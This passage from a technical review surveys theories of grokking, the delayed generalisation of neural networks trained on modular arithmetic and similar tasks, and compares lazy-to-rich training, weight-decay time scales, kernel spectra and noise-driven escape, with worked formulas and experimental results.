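*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this behaviour in small transformers that learned to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 3 × 40 is 120, which wraps round to 23, so 23 divided by 40 is 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order. It trained on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and was tested on the other half.

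| Training steps | Accuracy on training equations | Accuracy on held-out equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About chance (1%) |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | Starting to rise |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Increasing the training set size P shortens this delay, because generalisation comes sooner while the time needed to fit the training set hardly changes. In diffusion models, more data instead postpones memorisation. On another task, multiplying permutations of five objects, the networks fitted their training data in 1,000 to 10,000 steps. When they trained on 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times longer. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves rose at closer to the same time.

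### Fitting first, learning features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it starts in the lazy regime and leaves it late. It first fits the training data with nearly fixed features, which generalise badly, and later learns features that suit the task. Their simplest example is a network with H hidden neurons and a quadratic target:

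f(x) = (α/H) Σ_i σ(w_i·x), with σ(z) = z + (ε/2)z², and y = ½(u·x)².

The constant α scales the output, and a larger α keeps the network lazy for longer. The constant ε determines how well the initial kernel suits the target. When ε is small, the kernel strongly favours linear functions of the input, which are useless for this target.

As with other single-index targets, a lazy network needs far more examples than one that learns the direction u. For d-dimensional inputs, the lazy network needs about d²/(2ε) examples, while the other needs a number roughly proportional to d. With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 10,000 examples for the lazy network and a few hundred for the other. Grokking is possible between these two numbers, such as at P = 1,000, where the network cannot generalise with its initial features but can with better ones.

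In their experiments, the network first fitted a linear function, so the training loss fell while the test loss rose. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights turned towards u, the linear part shrank and the test loss fell. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Changing α had the same effect on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a transformer trained on modular addition.

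In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied only the labels, using the eigenvectors of the initial kernel as targets, in order of strength. The network generalised at once on the strongest eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.

Grokking does not require weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Many researchers had explained grokking by weight decay slowly replacing a solution with large weights by one with smaller weights, but Kumar and colleagues found it without weight decay in networks whose weights grew throughout training. They identify what controls the delay, but give no formula for its length or for the number of examples required.

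### How the output layer teaches the hidden layer

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, examined how a network with one hidden layer starts to learn features. Let F hold the hidden neurons' responses, with one row per training example and one column per neuron. Let V be the output weights and Y the correct answers, with a 1 in the column of the right answer and 0 elsewhere. For squared error, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is

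G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ,

the remaining error multiplied by the output weights. Tian subtracts averages over the examples from Y and F, which this notation leaves out.

At the start, V is random, so G is mostly noise and the hidden layer learns little. The output layer learns quickly because it only has to fit the answers from random features. In the first few steps, it moves to V ≈ tFᵀY, where t is training time. The error is still about Y, so

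G ≈ t·YYᵀF.

As the output layer fits the training answers, the error shrinks and G shrinks with it. Weight decay of strength λ stops the fit from becoming exact and leaves an error roughly proportional to λY. The gradient then settles at

G ∝ λ·YYᵀF.

Both formulas contain YYᵀF, which adds up each neuron's responses over all training examples with the same answer. The table shows this for one neuron and four invented examples of addition.

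| Example | Answer | Response | Response minus average | Push from YYᵀF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The neuron happened to respond more to 3 + 5, and the gradient now also increases its response to 2 + 6. Pairs with the same sum are like synonyms in the RHM, and the gradient pushes the neuron to respond to them similarly.

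Tian divides training into three stages according to this gradient.

| Stage | What learns | Gradient at the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy learning | The output layer fits random features | Noise at first, then a growing signal YYᵀF |
| Independent feature learning | Each hidden neuron learns separately | λ·YYᵀF |
| Interactive feature learning | Hidden neurons adjust to one another | Directed at features that are still missing |

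In the independent stage, the push on a neuron depends only on its own responses. Tian proved that each neuron then climbs an energy function,

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the inputs and w is the neuron's weight vector. The energy is high when the neuron's total response differs strongly between answers. Its local maxima are the features that neurons can learn.

For modular addition with σ(z) = z², a neuron's weights at these maxima form a wave of a single frequency across the input numbers. Squaring the sum cos A + cos B produces the term cos(A + B), which depends only on the sum of the two numbers. For M numbers, about 2M neurons of this kind can produce every answer, while memorising every pair requires M² neurons.

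The neurons start to interact once their responses overlap. Tian proved that neurons with similar responses then push each other apart. If the network has learned only some of the frequencies, the energy function changes so that its only maxima are the missing frequencies.

### How many examples keep a feature learnable?

With too few examples, random gaps in the training set can destroy these maxima. Tian proved that features of dimension k survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the training set size is at least of order

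P ≈ k² M log(M/δ).

The dimension k comes from group theory and equals 1 for modular addition. Without the constant and δ, the formula gives about 300 of the 5,041 pairs for M = 71 (6%) and 615 of the 16,129 pairs for M = 127 (4%). In Tian's experiments, the share of pairs at which test accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 also fell in proportion to log(M)/M.

The proof assumes that the task is multiplication or addition in a finite group, that the neurons square their inputs and that the training pairs are a uniform random sample. It covers whether a good feature remains a local maximum, but not whether training reaches it. With M = 127 and 20% of the pairs, networks trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned the waves, while one trained at 0.005 reached a memorising solution with higher energy.

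Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated Tian's main experiment with M = 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40% of the pairs. Across 15 runs, training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25, and test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102. Without weight decay, test accuracy never passed 50% in 400 epochs.

The replication also checked the predicted repulsion on the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. The sign was right for 86.5% of pairs at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. So repulsion was common before the network generalised and became more consistent afterwards, with no sharp start to the interactive stage.

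A separate set of runs varied the weight decay, λ. The last column is the number of epochs minus 25, multiplied by λ. The 25 epochs are for fitting the training data, assuming this takes equally long at every λ.

| Weight decay λ | Epoch of generalisation | λ × (epoch − 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (one run) | 1,527 | 0.015 |
| 0.00005 | 312 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 174 | 0.015 |
| 0.0002 | 101 | 0.015 |
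| 0.0005 | 102 | 0.039 |

The delay after fitting is almost exactly proportional to 1/λ for the four smallest values of λ, as expected if the gradient that trains the hidden layer is proportional to λ. At the largest value, something else limits the speed. Tian does not calculate how long each stage lasts, so the theory explains this proportionality but not the value 0.015.

In Tian's account, grokking can also occur without weight decay if enough of the early signal reaches the hidden layer before the error vanishes. Tian suggests that Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay because plain gradient descent may take longer to fit the data than the Adam optimiser, giving the hidden layer more time to learn.

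### Weight decay acting on the kernel

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, start from the same leftover error but follow the network's kernel instead of its neurons. Let κ be the kernel's eigenvalue for one direction in the outputs, which measures how easily the current features can change the outputs in that direction. In a two-layer network without biases, if the kernel stays fixed, weight decay leaves a share

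2λ/(κ + 2λ)

of the target in that direction unlearned. For λ = 0.01, this is 2% when κ = 1 and 50% when κ = 0.02. The largest errors therefore remain in directions that the current features represent poorly.

In a real network, this error also changes the kernel. Under the theory's assumptions, it increases κ in the directions the task needs, while weight decay reduces κ everywhere. Both effects are proportional to λ, so the kernel changes over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. The network gets each test example right once κ is large enough in the relevant directions. If many examples need about the same κ, test accuracy jumps even though κ grows smoothly.

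Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 and found that wave patterns in its kernel sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy was already saturated for much of this time. They then trained 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers, each with a different combination of η and λ. In both sets, among the runs that grokked, test accuracy rose at a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). Very strong weight decay prevented generalisation, and even stronger decay prevented the networks from fitting the training data.

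The theory follows one direction at a time and assumes without proof that the error strengthens the kernel in that direction. The curves that Pracher and colleagues compare with the experiments also contain constants fitted to the observed boundaries. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence for the dependence on η and λ than for the proposed growth of κ.

### Escape from a metastable state

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) attribute the delay in generalisation to random noise from small training batches. They argue that weight decay can create a barrier in the loss that traps a network until a rare run of noise carries it across.

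The barrier appears in linear networks with at least three layers. If a mode has strength a in the whole network, each of three balanced layers has strength a^(1/3), so the loss with weight decay is

½(s − a)² + (3λ/2)a^(2/3),

where s is the mode's full strength. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at a = 0, rises to 0.5005 at a = 0.001 and then falls to about 0.145 near a = 0.9. A network at a = 0 has to climb slightly before it can descend. With two layers, the penalty is λa, and there is no barrier when λ is smaller than s.

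Ersoy and Wiesner trained three-layer networks with two modes to learn. From ordinary random weights, the network learned both in about 10 epochs. To get the network stuck, they first trained it with stronger weight decay until it lost the weaker mode, then reduced the weight decay. It then took about 5,500 epochs to recover that mode. When it had lost both modes, recovery took more than 10,000 epochs.

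The escape time followed the law for a particle that random heat pushes over a barrier:

ln(escape time) = constant + cB/η,

where B is the batch size and c depends on the barrier. If the second term multiplies the escape time by 100, halving η makes this factor 10,000. In theories based on the slow action of weight decay, halving η only doubles the delay.

This is good evidence for noise-driven escape in deliberately trapped linear networks, but weaker evidence that it explains ordinary grokking. Randomly initialised networks had no long delay, and a linear network cannot memorise noisy examples. In an experiment with 25 training examples, the training error levelled off above zero, and the training and test errors both fell when the network escaped, so the network had missed a mode rather than memorised the data. Kumar and colleagues also found grokking with plain gradient descent, which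 has no batch noise.

### Delays when the features never change

A model with fixed features can also grok. Take f(x) = θ_1x_1 + θ_2x_2, where the correct answer is always zero and the only training example is x = (1, 0). Start with θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. Each step then multiplies the two weights by

1 − η − ηλ = 0.8999 for θ_1, and 1 − ηλ = 0.9999 for θ_2.

The training example depends only on θ_1, which falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. New examples with a nonzero x_2 also depend on θ_2, which only weight decay reduces. θ_2 falls below 0.01 after about 46,000 steps, although the features x_1 and x_2 have not changed.

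Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this happens in general when a linear model with fixed features has many more weights than training examples. If the model can represent the target, the weight decay λ is small and the training set is large enough, the training error falls early, but the test error stays high for a time of order 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, before becoming small. Halving λ doubles the delay without slowing the initial fit. Their experiments with linear models matched these predictions, and the delay depended on λ in a similar way in two-layer networks with both layers trained.

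Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the exact time scale for linear models trained with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to each new one. If the fraction added is μ, the delay is about

((1 − μ)/(ηλ)) · ln(A/ε).

Here A is the initial size of the weights that affect new examples but not the training examples, and ε is the size at which they no longer matter. With momentum μ = 0.9, the delay is ten times shorter than without momentum. In a network trained on modular addition, the measured delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − μ)/(ηλ). Kim also found that changing features affected these results, so the linear formula does not fully describe that network.

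Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, another kind of kernel method. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) explains a case of grokking that needs neither weight decay nor feature learning. Delayed generalisation alone therefore does not show that a model has discovered the structure of its task.

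The sudden jump in accuracy is not such a sign either. Suppose every test error shrinks as e^(−t/1000) and an answer counts as correct once its error is below 0.01. Accuracy then jumps from 0 to 100% at t ≈ 4,600, although the errors shrink smoothly. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that the sharp rise in linear models can be an artefact of such a threshold. Conversely, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model that has nearly learned the right feature but still falls short of the chosen accuracy because other parts of its fit remain wrong.

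### Why 1/(ηλ) cannot identify the cause

Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of each weight per step, so any process that depends on it tends to take about 1/(ηλ) steps.

| Account | What changes during the delay | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy to feature learning | Features move away from their initial values | Grows with α and does not need weight decay |
| Tian's stages | Hidden neurons follow a gradient proportional to λ | About 1/λ when weight decay is small |
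| Weight decay acting on the kernel | The kernel strengthens in useful directions | About 1/(ηλ) |
| Escape from a metastable state | Noise carries the network over a barrier | Exponential in B/η |
| Fixed features | Unused weights shrink | About 1/(ηλ) |

Pracher and colleagues state that timing of this kind does not distinguish feature learning from fixed features. The 1/λ pattern in the replication of Tian's experiment has the same limitation. The law also cannot cover every case of grokking, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division experiment, and a delay of 1/(ηλ) would have been infinite.

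Other measurements can distinguish between the explanations. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, networks with very large α behaved like their initial kernel and ended with poor test loss, so good performance required new features. A direct test would be to freeze the hidden layers as soon as the network fits its training data and train only the output layer. If the network still generalised at the usual time, the features it already had would be sufficient.

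Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, changed the speed of feature learning in a transformer trained on addition modulo 117 by varying the learning rate while rescaling the weights to keep their overall size fixed. Learning rates that produced grokking also changed the features faster, and raising the rate during training could trigger grokking at any point. This is better evidence for feature learning than the delay alone. A fall in the weights' overall size cannot explain the result, because that size was fixed.

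No complete proof yet connects grokking to the end of the lazy regime. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) rigorously analyses both the early kernel behaviour and the later feature-learning behaviour. But Xu and colleagues point out that it guarantees convergence only to a point that meets certain necessary conditions for an optimum, not to a solution that generalises.

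### Grokking in deeper networks

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits, starting with weights eight times their usual size. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks took longer both to fit the data and to generalise. With 7,000, the 4-layer network generalised without a delay, but test accuracy in the deeper two rose in two steps. Both steps came later in the 12-layer network than in the 8-layer one, and its test accuracy between the steps was lower.

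Fan and colleagues also measured the rank of each layer's activations, roughly the number of independent directions they span. In the 12-layer network, the rank fell at first, rose during the first improvement in test accuracy and fell again during the second. The overall size of the weights decreased smoothly through both improvements.

Weight decay had a less simple effect than a 1/(ηλ) law predicts. With 2,000 images, the network failed to generalise at λ = 0.005, grokked at 0.01 and improved in two steps at 0.05. With 5,000 images, it generalised without a delay at 0.005, the smallest value, where the law predicts the longest delay.

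The effect of depth on grokking varies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that four of five 2-layer networks grokked on modular addition, but none of five 4-layer networks did within the training budget. Three of five 8-layer networks grokked, but they were wider and had residual connections, normalisation and a limit on gradient size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

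### Does the delay belong to a layer or a level?

In networks with one hidden layer, there is good evidence that the delay involves the hidden layer. Tian measured the weights over time and found a large change in the output weights, followed by one in the hidden weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) similarly links the delay to the embedding layer, which turns each number into a list of values. In modular addition, these lists gradually form a circle after the network has memorised its training data.

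Tian argues that the hidden layers of deeper networks should learn in order, from layer 1 upwards. Once the output layer has fitted the random features, a useful gradient passes down to layer 1. Layer 1 learns first because it receives the original input, while the layers above it receive the output of random layers, which Tian treats as noise.

This argument is not a proof, and it has a weakness. In the lazy stage, the output layer can fit the training data from random features. Those features therefore contain some signal, and layer 2 might also learn from them before layer 1 has finished. In Bruna's model, where all the layers start together, no layer gains a lasting lead.

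Fan and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer's activations and found that its accuracy rose in all layers as test accuracy rose. This does not establish the order in which the layers improved because, as with other comparisons of representations, an improvement in layer 1 alone could raise the accuracy in every layer above it. Measuring the change in each layer's own weights, or freezing one layer at a time, would be more informative.

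None of these experiments links a delay to a level of the data. The frequencies in modular addition are alternative features that don't combine into larger ones, and nobody knows the levels of the digit images. The two steps in accuracy might correspond to two levels or come from a change in how strongly the network compresses its activations.

This could be tested with the RHM. A classifier with a large output scale α would start in the lazy regime, and a training set slightly larger than n_c m^L would give it enough examples to learn the grammar. If it fitted the training labels early and generalised late, its synonym sensitivities between those two points would show which levels it was still learning. If the sensitivities fell one level at a time, each level would account for a separate part of the delay. If they all stayed high and then fell together, the delay would come before the network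 had learned any level.
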